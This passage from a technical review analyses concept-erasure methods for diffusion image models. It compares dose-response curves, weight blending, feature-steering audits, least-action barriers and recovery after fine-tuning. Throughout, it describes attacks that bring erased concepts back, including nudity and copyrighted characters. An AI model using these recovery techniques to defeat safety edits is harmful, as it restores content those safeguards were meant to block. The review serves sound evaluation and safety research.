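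| Method | Concept's name as prompt | Textual inversion | Noise probe | Diffusion completion | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.7 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
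| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 69.1 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's name. Textual inversion reveals large differences between them, and these match the curves. Recovery was 0.6% and 6.2% for the two methods with straight curves, compared with 31.8% and 65.9% for the two with flattening curves. The noise probe and diffusion completion separate these four methods into the same two pairs.

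This agreement is limited evidence for the proposed link. Picking two of the four methods at random as the destructive pair would select the two most resistant ones one time in six. According to the workshop paper, the researchers also proposed the two categories because of the pattern of vulnerability to attacks, and then found the traced images consistent with those categories, so the test was not a blind prediction.

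The curves are also weak evidence of how much of a concept an edit removes. The curves for ESD-x and ESD-u both flatten, yet textual inversion recovered the concept about twice as often from ESD-x. ESD even ranks as a deep removal on barrier measurements, another test of how deep an edit goes.

#### Why inpainting looks different

The inpainting results seem to contradict those from the other probes. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the images for every method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Taken at face value, this would mean that gradient ascent left most of the concept intact.

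The design of the test could be a simpler explanation. The hole measured 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, or about 19% of the picture. The classifier judged the whole picture, including the 81% that came from the original, and a church with a badly filled square in the middle may still look like a church. The test lacks a control for this, which would be the classifier's accuracy on the pictures before any model fills the hole.

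Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the filled square alone matched the concept. Those scores should be more informative, but the two versions of the paper disagree about them:

| | Gradient ascent | Task vector | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| May 2025 preprint | 24.8 | 25.9 | 23.9 |

The same three numbers appear in the workshop paper and the preprint but are attached to different methods, so one version probably has them in the wrong columns. In the workshop paper, the two destructive methods score lowest, as the theory predicts. In the preprint, ESD-u scores lower than either of them, and the researchers describe task vectors as comparable to the less robust methods on this probe. Until it is clear which order is right, the inpainting results support neither side.

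#### More help from the original model

Diffusion completion comes closest to the pharmacological design, in which researchers vary elicitation effort as well as the edit. Lu and colleagues had the original model complete the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps before the edited model took over. Going from 5 steps to 10 raised recovery from 37.8% to 54.8% under ESD-x and from 42.7% to 62.1% under UCE, but only from 1.1% to 3.2% under gradient ascent.

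STEREO looked almost as thorough as gradient ascent at the lower level of 5 steps, with 3.2% recovery, but its recovery rose to 21.2% at the higher level. A researcher who had stopped at 5 steps would have grouped the two methods together.

The head start gives away part of the answer, because the original model may already have drawn the outline of a church after 10 steps. The comparison therefore needs the same control as before, a model that never learned the concept. This control would also help with the noise probe, which keeps the best match from many attempts and is therefore more likely to find one by chance.

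#### When a search fails

Low recovery can also mean that the search was poor. For gradient ascent, the inputs that textual inversion found gave images with an average CLIP similarity of 22.7 to the concept, compared with 24.3 from typing the concept's name. The search therefore probably missed the best input, so the 0.6% recovery rate is weak evidence that no input can recover the concept.

Another attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, recovered the concept from the gradient-ascent model 6.5% of the time. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues describe cases in which the noise probe brought back a concept from gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both searches had failed. At least some of the concepts were therefore still partly present in the models. On the project page, they add a probe that steers generation with a separate classifier, and report traces of concepts even in models that had withstood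 other probes. They conclude there that most existing methods avoid a concept rather than truly eliminate it.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about avoidance. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that, across six methods including ESD and UCE, a small amount of further training often restored the erased concept and left performance on other content largely unchanged. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports reliable suppression for basic prompts but reproduction rates above 90% for some other kinds of input. Neither result confirms that gradient ascent or task vectors destroy anything. *Erased or Dormant?* didn't test either method, so its relearning evidence covers only the avoidance half of the claim.

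### Explaining the shapes by the training objective

How the methods work suggests a more mundane reason to expect these curves, though no experiment has yet tested it.

ESD trains the model towards a fixed target. Write Δ for the prompt's pull in the original model, ε(x, prompt) − ε(x). Before training, the model's estimate for the prompt is ε(x) + Δ. The target is ε(x) − ηΔ. Suppose that training has covered a fraction p of the distance between them and has left the estimate without a prompt unchanged. The guided estimate is then

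ε(x) + g · [1 − p(1 + η)] · Δ

Gandikota and colleagues used η = 1 in one of their ESD-u erasures and generated images with g = 7.5. At those settings, the pull towards the concept starts at 7.5, falls to 0 when training is halfway to the target, and ends at −7.5. At the halfway point the model generates images as if it had no prompt, and beyond it the model steers away from the concept. A model steering away from churches can still generate almost any other subject, which would explain why ESD's replacements are so varied.

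Training towards a fixed target also tends to slow down as the remaining gap shrinks. If each tenth of the run closed a fifth of the remaining gap, the model would cover 67% of the original distance by the middle of the run and 89% by the end. Three quarters of the movement would come in the first half, which gives a sublinear curve.

Gradient ascent has no target of this kind, so the error on the concept's images can keep growing, and nothing in the objective slows the training. A model that moved by the same amount at each step would trace a straight line. For task vectors, a straight line is almost guaranteed, because the dose α moves the weights along a fixed direction, and small changes in weights usually produce roughly proportional changes in output.

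None of this depends on whether the edit left the concept intact. ESD-x and ESD-u give some support to the argument. They share an objective but train different parts of the network, and their curves have the same general shape even though the concept is much easier to recover from one than from the other. At least within this pair, the shape is associated with the objective rather than with how much of the concept survives.

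### Where each curve stops

The curves are also hard to compare because the horizontal axis runs from 0% to 100% of each edit, and the edits are measured in different units. If 100% means the settings used in the rest of the study, it stands for 60 small training steps under gradient ascent, 200 steps at twice that learning rate under ESD, and a coefficient of 1.75 for a task vector. Gandikota and colleagues trained the ESD-u erasure mentioned above for 1,000 iterations at half the learning rate Lu and colleagues used, which is two and a half times as much training by the rough measure of iterations times learning rate.

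This matters because the beginning of a curve that levels off looks straight. Suppose two methods follow the same Hill curve with a slope of 1, but one stops at a fifth of its EC50 while the other continues to five times its EC50. The first would make 55% of its total movement in the first half of its dose range, which is hard to distinguish from a straight line. The second would make 86%.

Gradient ascent may well have stopped early, because Lu and colleagues kept its training short to avoid ruining the model. The CLIP scores fit this possibility. The unedited model's images score about 30 for similarity to the concept's name. Gradient ascent lowered this to 24.3 and task vectors to 23.1, while the ESD methods lowered it to about 21. By this measure, the methods with straight curves moved less far from the concept. But replacements that resemble the original, such as one dog for another,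 would also keep the scores higher, so they don't establish that these methods stopped early.

### Damage to the rest of the model

The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of images after gradient ascent and 60.4% after task vectors, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Task vectors also harmed unrelated concepts more than ESD did. The supposedly destructive methods therefore caused more general damage, which could contribute to both their curves and their resistance to recovery.

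General damage from gradient ascent probably can't explain all of the resistance. The unedited model's images pass the classifier about 78% of the time, so gradient ascent preserved roughly two thirds of the accuracy on unrelated concepts. If the same loss applied to the erased concept, a recovery rate like UCE's 71.2% would fall to about 48%. The actual rate was 0.6%, so gradient ascent clearly affected the target much more than the average unrelated concept.

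The curves are more exposed to this problem because blurred or distorted images also move away from the original in CLIP's space, so a steady rise in distance could partly reflect a steady decline in quality. In *Erasing More than Intended?*, Amara and colleagues (2025) tested erasure with over 100 concepts and found that it suppressed some untargeted concepts, with distortions and lower image quality. The traced curves cover only the erased concepts, not unrelated ones.

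### Separating the explanations

Lu and colleagues themselves raise another alternative in the workshop paper, noting that ESD trains on a particular prompt, whereas gradient ascent and task vectors learn from example images. An edit tied to a prompt may be easier to bypass with a different input, whatever its curve looks like. The contrast is imperfect because their gradient-ascent training also paired the images with prompts.

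In the four methods with dose-response curves, the proposed mechanism, the training objective, the role of the prompt and the amount of general damage all vary together. More images or finer doses wouldn't separate their effects. Researchers would need methods that combine these factors differently.

One option is to run gradient ascent on the cross-attention layers alone, which would combine an open-ended objective with an edit that probably only cuts the link between a word and an image. If the curve was straight and textual inversion recovered the concept easily, a straight curve could not be a sign that an edit had destroyed the concept. The reverse test would be to train the whole denoising network towards a fixed target until the concept resisted every probe, then check whether the curve still levelled off. STEREO would be a convenient starting point because it resists most of the probes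 and its training differs from gradient ascent.

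## Blending original and unlearned image-model weights

Lu and colleagues measured how much an edited model's images had changed. A classifier that only detects whether the concept is present can give a very different curve. In a study of continual unlearning, Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of an original image model with those of an unlearned copy. As they raised the unlearned share, the classifier detected the concept in nearly 100% of images over most of the range, then its accuracy dropped sharply to 0%. They conclude that concept erasure is "all-or-nothing". But either the classifier or the network itself can turn a gradual change into a step, whether the edit hid the concept or destroyed it.

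### The blending experiment

The blend lies on a straight line between two sets of weights:

blended weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights

At α = 0.3, every weight has moved 30% of the way to its unlearned value.

The original model came from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for erasure methods. It is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to generate 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, and the benchmark's classifiers identify the correct style or object more than 98% of the time. To score a style, Lee and colleagues generate five images of each of eight objects in that style. To score an object, they generate five images of it in each of 12 styles.

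The unlearned copy was probably made with Concept Ablation (ConAbl), the method used in most of the paper's experiments. ConAbl trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a harmless replacement, called an anchor.

Below the threshold, which differed between concepts, Lee and colleagues could not tell the blended model's images from the original model's by eye. They also report sharp transitions in the retention metrics, which measure accuracy on concepts the edit was meant to preserve. Damage to neighbouring concepts could explain these transitions. When they erased the style "Abstractionism", accuracy fell more for other styles whose names were closer to it in the model's text embeddings.

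Where a threshold falls partly depends on when the unlearning stopped. In some other experiments, Lee and colleagues checked the model every 100 training steps and stopped once the classifier missed the concept in 99% of images. A single concept took 300 or 400 steps, so the model reached 99% in the last third or quarter of its training. If the weights moved steadily in a straight line, a blend with that model would also have a late threshold, whatever the edit had done to the concept, and training for twice as long would move a threshold from 0.8 to 0.4.

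### Two shapes that both look abrupt

Lu and colleagues also used the word "abrupt" for the ESD methods, but their distance curves for ESD rise early and then flatten, whereas the curve in the blending experiment is flat at first and drops late.

A single edit can produce a distance curve that rises early and then levels off, and an accuracy curve that stays flat and then drops late. Suppose the distance between the edited and original images grows with the dose a as 1.25a/(a + 0.25), so that it reaches 1 at the full dose, a = 1. At a = 0.25 the distance is already 0.625. If the classifier recognises the concept until the distance reaches 0.9, its accuracy stays at 100% until a is about 0.64 and then drops to 0%.

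The task vector results allow a closer comparison, because blending also moves the weights along a fixed direction. Lu and colleagues plotted the distance between images and got a roughly straight line, while Lee and colleagues plotted classifier accuracy and got a step. The difference in response measure is an obvious possible cause, but the two studies also used different models, concepts and edits.

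### How a classifier can create a step

In a made-up example, a concept score falls steadily with the dose a, as 4 − 8a. A classifier detects the concept with probability logistic(score/T), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a smaller T pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1.

| Dose a | Score | Classifier with T = 0.2 | Classifier with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 100% | 92% |
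| 0.4 | 0.8 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.8 | −2.4 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | −4 | 0% | 2% |

With T = 0.2, the classifier's output falls from 98% to 2% between a = 0.4 and a = 0.6. At a = 0.4, the score has lost four fifths of its starting value, but the output is still 98%. With T = 1, the same score gives a gentle S-shaped curve across the whole range. A classifier that outputs only its first choice is the extreme case, and its curve is a step at a = 0.5.

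Researchers have had much the same argument about language models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models because of the metric used. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95. Steady progress on digits then looks like a late jump in correct answers. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that, even with a continuous metric, some abilities appear only once the model's training loss falls below a threshold. A jump alone therefore doesn't show that the metric caused it, though it may have.

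A decisive classifier also can't fully explain the blending result. Each image has its own tipping point, the α at which the classifier stops recognising the concept in it. If the tipping points were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, the share of recognised images would fall in a straight line over that range, even though each image flipped abruptly. A steep fall means the tipping points are close together across different objects and starting noise.

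The images are further evidence. If a style had been fading steadily, someone comparing the pictures would probably have noticed well before the classifier changed its answer. Lee and colleagues saw no difference until the threshold, which suggests that part of the plateau comes from the image model. Inspection by eye is coarse, though. The classifier's raw score and the distance between images at each α would be better measures, because both can change while the label and the general look stay the same.

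### Networks that absorb small changes

Trained networks absorb small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually replace one prompt's activations with another's, just after a language model's first layer. The output hardly changes within a "stable region" and changes sharply at its boundary. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and with model size. Going from one prompt to another usually crosses only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switch on or off. A sharp step in the output therefore needn't come from a single unit switching on or off.

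Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for the same pattern by measuring speed. They drew a circle through two activations taken from ordinary text, passed points on the circle through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the input went round at a constant rate. The output moved slowly near each of the two activations and quickly in between, which would appear as a plateau followed by a jump on a plot of distance against dose. Artificial activations with similar statistics had no fast zone between them. The height of that zone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996 across the models tested, where 0.5 is chance.

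Like the speed measurement, the next experiment doesn't rely on a classifier's label. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer by increasing angles and measured how far this moved the activations near the model's end. In six language models, small rotations had little effect. They define the "plateau-breaking angle" as the angle at which the distance passes a threshold, by default half of a maximum. Any curve that rises from zero to its maximum passes the halfway point, so the angle by itself doesn't establish a plateau.

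Its dependence on direction is more informative. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards single concepts, such as wealth or gender, and towards mixtures of two. They fitted

x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the two parts of the disturbance, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau on its own. If only the total size mattered, p would be 2. For concept directions it was about 2.3, which means that an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a single-concept disturbance to have the same effect. For random directions p was about 2. An edit aimed squarely at one concept could therefore have a slightly earlier threshold than an equally large edit spread over several, even if both did the same thing to the stored knowledge.

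A plateau followed by a late drop also appears in experiments that don't try to erase anything. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), researchers added noise to the layers of a model that names pictures. With noise in the upper layers, correct answers persisted until the noise passed 1.6 standard deviations, then declined rapidly. Noise in the lowest layers mostly caused the model to give no response.

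These are language models, and most of the experiments disturb activations rather than weights. Blending weights does change the activations at every layer, so an image model could plausibly absorb small blends in the same way. Lee and colleagues made random changes to the U-Net's weights and found that the training error on retained concepts has little curvature near the original weights and more curvature further away. This result may not apply to blending, because an unlearning edit isn't random and the measurement covers the concepts the model was supposed to keep.

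### Overwriting a concept with its replacement

Lee and colleagues also found that the weight changes in anchor-based methods such as ConAbl depend mainly on the replacement concept. They interpret unlearning as overwriting the old concept with the replacement.

*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes erasing several objects towards the same empty concept, after which the images for all of them tended to collapse into the same thing. The objects faded gradually as the number of training steps increased, so not every erasure looks abrupt.

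The evidence concerns what the model now generates from the concept's name, whereas "overwriting" suggests that the old content is gone. *Distill, Forget, Repeat* (2025) takes the opposite view, that mapping a concept to a fixed placeholder suppresses it rather than truly unlearning it. A dependence on the replacement is compatible with either view, because the name can be redirected whether or not the old content remains in the model.

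The mathematics of cross-attention shows how redirection alone could produce the step. Cross-attention turns the embedding E(c) of a concept's name into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, by multiplying it by two matrices. Write W for either matrix in the original model and W′ for the same matrix after unlearning. In the blended model, the result is

[(1 − α)W + αW′] · E(target) = (1 − α) · W·E(target) + α · W′·E(target)

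This changes linearly with α, with no threshold. If an edit changes only these matrices, any abrupt change in the images must arise later, in the rest of the image model or in the classifier.

Now suppose that the overwriting is perfect, so that the edited model treats the target's name exactly as the original model treats the anchor's. Then W′·E(target) = W·E(anchor), and the blend becomes

W · [(1 − α) · E(target) + α · E(anchor)]

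The original model would compute this from a mixture of the two names, so blending the weights would be equivalent to blending the prompts in that model.

Blending prompts can produce steps too. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows images generated from mixtures of two prompts' embeddings. The picture switched abruptly between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5 in the sweep from "English Springer" to "Border Collie", and between 0.4 and 0.7 in the sweep to "Golf Ball". The change was gradual for "Church", "French Horn" and "Garbage Truck". The weights stayed the same throughout each sweep, so these steps can't be a sign that the model was losing the English springer.

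Researchers could test this by blending the weights for several targets and anchors, blending the same pairs of prompts in the original model, and comparing the thresholds. No one seems to have done so. If the thresholds matched, redirection would explain the step. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because ConAbl can change other parts of the network and real prompts contain several words.

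### A useful score below the threshold

The small network in *Hidden, Not Deleted* shows how much an output that has fallen to zero can conceal. The network calculates a score s for feature B, adds a bias b, and outputs

max(0, s + b)

This clipping function is called a ReLU. An edit that steadily lowers b will lower the output until it reaches zero. The scores still differ between inputs with B and inputs without it, but the ReLU turns them all into zeros. Raising b again can restore those differences in the output, but it can't correct scores that are in the wrong order.

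In the main version of the experiment, Samanta and colleagues placed B and another feature, A, in exactly opposite directions in the network's four internal numbers. A linear edit that removed B's direction would have removed A's as well. To suppress B, they added a penalty on its output to the usual reconstruction error.

The penalty didn't require a threshold. For a true value t, the network minimises

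(output − t)²/16 + output²

and the best output is t/17, a faint but accurate copy. In practice, training pushed most of the B outputs to zero. An objective that rewards gradual shrinking can therefore still end in clipping.

Restoring the original bias brought back most of the detection score, but across 100 networks with this geometry, and with a cut-off that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. Samanta and colleagues also produced a dose-response curve for recovery, with inputs that lacked B as the control. As they moved the bias gradually from its suppressed value to its original one, the average outputs for inputs with and without B moved apart.

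The result depends on the architecture. With a trainable layer added between the compressed numbers and the output, suppression lowered the detection score from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The added layer had also changed during suppression, so restoring the output alone couldn't fully reverse the effect.

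Replacing the ReLU with a GELU, a smooth function that doesn't clip all negative values to zero, reduced the typical size of the B output from 0.136 to 0.007. The detection score barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. Whether B appeared to almost vanish or stay the same would therefore have depended on whether one plotted output size or detection.

Conversely, the information can fade while the output stays at zero. Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks, let the compressing half learn, and trained only the other 15 outputs. This objective did not penalise B, but B's contribution to the internal numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training without B in the inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. The network had reduced B's contribution because B interfered with the other outputs. A curve of B's output would probably have stayed flat near zero throughout,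 even as the network moved from suppression towards removal.

### What a step can establish

The two detectors described at the beginning both stopped firing at half strength, although one edit shrank the signal's weight and the other only added an opposing bias.

Spare receptors make the drop come even later. If a dose destroyed receptors in direct proportion, the tissue with a reserve of τ = 100 could still reach a 91% response after losing nine tenths of them. The destruction would proceed at a constant rate, but someone who plotted the response might well conclude that nothing happened until the very end. If image models store concepts with a similar reserve, steady removal would produce a long plateau and a late collapse.

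So the all-or-nothing result is weak evidence about whether the concept survived, but better evidence about partial edits. If a concept's threshold is at α = 0.9, an edit applied at 80% strength gives almost no protection against a plain prompt, even if it changes the weights a lot. With the same threshold, someone who has both sets of weights can restore the concept by moving the unlearned model a little over a tenth of the way towards the original.

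That recovery has the washout problem, because the original weights already contain the concept. A better control would be the same Stable Diffusion checkpoint fine-tuned on every UnlearnCanvas style except the target. Researchers could then blend the unlearned model towards this control. If the target style came back, it would probably have come from the unlearned model, provided that neither the control nor the starting checkpoint could produce the style on its own.

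## How hard an erased image concept must be pushed to return

The tracing and blending experiments varied the edit. Researchers can also keep the edit fixed and vary the elicitation effort from the pharmacological design, which here means how hard they push the edited model to produce the concept again. If a slight push brings back an erased church, the edit presumably left most of the concept in place, but if it takes an enormous push, perhaps little was left. Two audits from 2026 measure the push in different ways, and one of them ranks ESD as deep removal, although Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance. The push can also supply information about the concept, so the church's return doesn't prove that the model had kept the concept.

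### Pushing with features from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Five of the methods, including ESD-x and UCE, changed only cross-attention layers, while the sixth, ESD-u, changed only other layers.

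The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement, and recorded the activations of the original and edited models. A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the original model's activations, translated these into features. For each feature they calculated A, which is how strongly and consistently it told cats from dogs in the original model, and R, the share of that difference (from 0 to 1) that survived the edit. They then chose the features with the highest

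A · (1 − R)

The audit used 30 features that responded to cats before the edit but not afterwards, ten from each of three blocks of the network. To push the edited model, it multiplied the original model's average cat–dog difference on those features by a strength α and added the result to the edited model's activations. The push was the same for every prompt, at every position in the image and at every step.

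The audit covered only cases where the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. About a fifth of candidate cases failed this requirement because the edited model still drew the concept without any push. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough usable cases. Shi and colleagues chose α from seven values between 0.5 and 32 on one set of scenes, then tested it on another. A combination counted as recovered if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often after a push with the chosen features than after one with random features, and a statistical test supported the difference.

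By that standard, 40 of the 67 combinations recovered, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. The total slightly overstates how well the method works, because it takes the better result from two rules for choosing the blocks. One rule gave 22 recoveries and the other 37. The table shows average detection rates under the rule that gave 37.

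| Push | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% | 40% |
| Whole average difference, without selecting features | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
| Another concept's features | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The researchers matched the pushes in size, so size alone can't explain the recoveries. They also pushed features whose cat–dog difference had survived the edit. Under the rule that gave 22 recoveries, pushing these features brought the concept back in 4% of images, compared with 22% for the features the edit had weakened.

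If a push fails to bring back an erased concept, that is only weak evidence that the edit removed it. Pushing along the selected features never brought Monet's style back in the ESD-u model, but pushing along the unselected average difference brought it back in 88% of images. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a failed push rules out recovery only for the directions, places and strengths they tested.

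Successes need checking too, because a detector can respond to a texture. Under the second rule, the detector found bicycles in every pushed test image from the five methods with a usable bicycle audit. The prompts also asked for a person, but only 1% of those images showed one, because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture. For Seurat under ESD-x, the success rate fell from 94% to 19% when the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's labels, which suggests that the push restored dots more reliably than Seurat's style.

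Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen some test images before settling the design. They then rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE, fixed every setting, and generated 48 images of new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 images after the push with chosen features and in none after a random push. It found a cat in only 21 of the original model's images, so the push restored about a third of the original detections, but the gain of 15 percentage points would have missed the study's threshold for recovery. In a small test on another image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the detector found the concept in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features, 8 with random ones and 6 with no push.

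### Strength and timing

If the strength needed for recovery measured how much an edit had removed, the sweep over α should show this. Shi and colleagues report the sweep for 72 audits, covering the 67 combinations under one rule and five early repeats under the other. The selected strength was 16 or 32 in 51 audits. In 31 of those, it was 32, the top of the range, so the grid cut the curve short and its maximum is unknown.

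The selected strength is a poor measure of how hard a concept is to recover, because it is the strength with the highest average detector score, which may be well above the smallest one that works. For Monet under SDErasure, another of the six methods, the selected strength was 0.5, the bottom of the range, even though no image passed the detector. The selected strength also depends on details of the audit. For cats erased with UCE, a pilot version of the audit selected 4 and the final version selected 32. An EC50 would be easier to compare between methods, but finding one requires a sweep in which the response reaches its ceiling.

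A strength of 32 is probably less extreme than it sounds. A strength of 1 adds the original model's average difference across whole images, including the background, and the difference at the cat itself is probably much larger. The activations also stayed mostly within their normal range, with an average of 0.4% of their dimensions outside it at the selected strengths, compared with 0.2% in the edited model without a push.

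Timing had a clearer effect. Pushing only during the first 25 of 50 steps gave an average success rate of 0.19, close to the 0.24 from pushing throughout, while pushing only during the second half gave 0.09. This fits how diffusion models work, since coarse shapes appear first. Seurat's style was the main exception. In one ESD-x audit, its success rate was 0.88 with pushing only in the second half and 0.06 with pushing only in the first, which makes sense if the push mostly added dots to a finished composition.

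### The least-action barrier

A different audit measures the push as a cost. In the method of Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, the edited model generates an image from the concept's name while an optimiser adds a correction to its noise estimate at each step. The optimiser looks for the cheapest set of corrections that ends in an image of the concept. It minimises

½ Σ ‖u_t‖² Δt + λ · max(0, τ − h)

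Here u_t is the correction at step t, Δt is the length of the step, h is the detector's score for the finished image, τ is the score the image needs, and λ sets the penalty for falling short. Because the correction is squared, doubling it quadruples its contribution to the total. Zhu calls the minimum the least-action barrier.

Under ideal conditions the barrier has an exact meaning:

barrier = −log P(concept)

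P is the probability that the edited model would generate the concept without corrections. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

Zhu computed the barrier for 31 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The mean was 257.6 nats for ESD (five models), 145.9 for UCE (13 models) and 4.2 for Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD (13 models). SLD steers away from a concept while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept is certainly still in the model. Zhu concludes that ESD removes the concept from the model's noise estimates, UCE does so moderately, and SLD leaves it untouched.

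The barriers can't be read as probabilities, though. A barrier of 257.6 nats would mean 1 chance in 10¹¹². A UCE model with churches erased had a barrier of 75.9 nats in a version of the test that requires two detectors to agree. That would mean 1 chance in 10³³, but the model generated churches in 85.9% of 1,500 ordinary images. The optimiser finds a small push that works, but not the smallest, and giving it more time lowered several barriers by about 40%. Zhu therefore relies only on how the barriers rank, which stayed the same in the four cases tested.

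The barrier rankings predict how often an erased concept still appears under ordinary prompts. Zhu compared pairs of methods on the same concept, and in all 18 pairs the method with the higher barrier produced the concept less often. Zhu also used the barrier to predict the order for concepts left out of the fitting, and the predictions were correct for all 18 pairs. Predictions from a much simpler measure, the distance the edit moved the cross-attention weights, were correct for 18 of 19 pairs. The barrier may therefore predict well largely because it reflects the size of the edit.

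Zhu also checked whether ESD's high barrier came from general damage to the model. On eight prompts unrelated to any erased concept, images matched their prompts about equally well under ESD (a CLIP score of 0.259), UCE (0.262) and the original model (0.262), so ESD had not broken the model's ability to follow prompts. Its images drifted further from the original model's, though, with a similarity of 0.78 against 0.84 for UCE. A more direct control would be to measure the barrier for a concept the edit was meant to leave alone, such as a golf ball in a model with churches erased. If that barrier had also risen, part of ESD's barrier would reflect a model that had become harder to push toward any concept.

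### Why ESD can look both deep and shallow

Zhu's ESD models are ESD-x, the version that Lu and colleagues found textual inversion could reverse almost as easily as UCE. The same conflict appears with RECE. Its average barrier on three objects was 277 nats, compared with 107 for UCE, but textual inversion recovered its erased concepts more than half the time. ESD-x and RECE change only the layers through which text enters, so any information about how a church looks in the rest of the network is still there. The feature audit also suggests that ESD-x is only slightly harder to reverse than UCE. Under the rule that gave 37 recoveries, Shi and colleagues recovered 9 of 13 concepts from UCE, 7 from ESD-x and 5 from ESD-u.

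The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Zhu keeps the concept's name as the prompt, so the corrections have to overcome whatever the edited model does in response to that name. Textual inversion searches for another input, which can avoid triggering that response.

At the settings worked through earlier, a fully trained ESD edit turns the prompt's pull from +7.5Δ into −7.5Δ, where Δ is the original pull towards the concept. An edit that only stopped the name from having any effect would leave a pull of 0. If the corrections have to restore the full +7.5Δ, they must add 15Δ to the ESD model but only 7.5Δ to the other. The barrier grows with the square of the correction, so it is four times as high for ESD, even if both models retain exactly the same amount of information about churches. This calculation is simplified, because the optimiser might find a route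 that needs smaller corrections than undoing the pull. But it shows that steering away from a concept can produce a high barrier without removing anything.

Zhu ran SLD at a single strength, so one test would be to increase it. SLD never changes the model's weights, so if its barrier rose to ESD's level at higher strengths, a high barrier could not be evidence of removal. Another test would be to compute the barrier with an empty prompt in both the original and the edited model, which would be closer to the unconditional likelihood in Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction.

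In pharmacological terms, the barrier measures how far an edit has shifted the curve to the right. Zhu also reports some data on the ceiling, which should fall if the edit removed the concept. When two detectors had to agree that the concept was back, the optimiser recovered it in all eight UCE models tested but in only two of the five ESD models. Either ESD removed more of the concept, or the search ended too early to recover it.

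Training length may also explain some of the disagreement. Zhu used the weights that ESD's developers released, while Lu and colleagues trained their own for 200 steps. If the released weights had the longer training that Gandikota and colleagues describe, Zhu tested a stronger dose of the same edit.

Some of the 31 models had a high barrier but still produced the erased concept under a text attack. Zhu doesn't claim that the barrier is conclusive and recommends using both kinds of test.

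### Recovery after brief fine-tuning

A third way to push is to train the edited model a little more. *Erased or Dormant?* gives detailed results for ESD and UCE on ten objects and five painters' styles after two kinds of fine-tuning. The first, DreamBooth, trains on a few pictures of the concept. The second reverses ESD's objective so that it steers the model towards the concept. Each run took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object.

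| Edit | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

The paper's text gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the ten objects in its own table average 48.8%.

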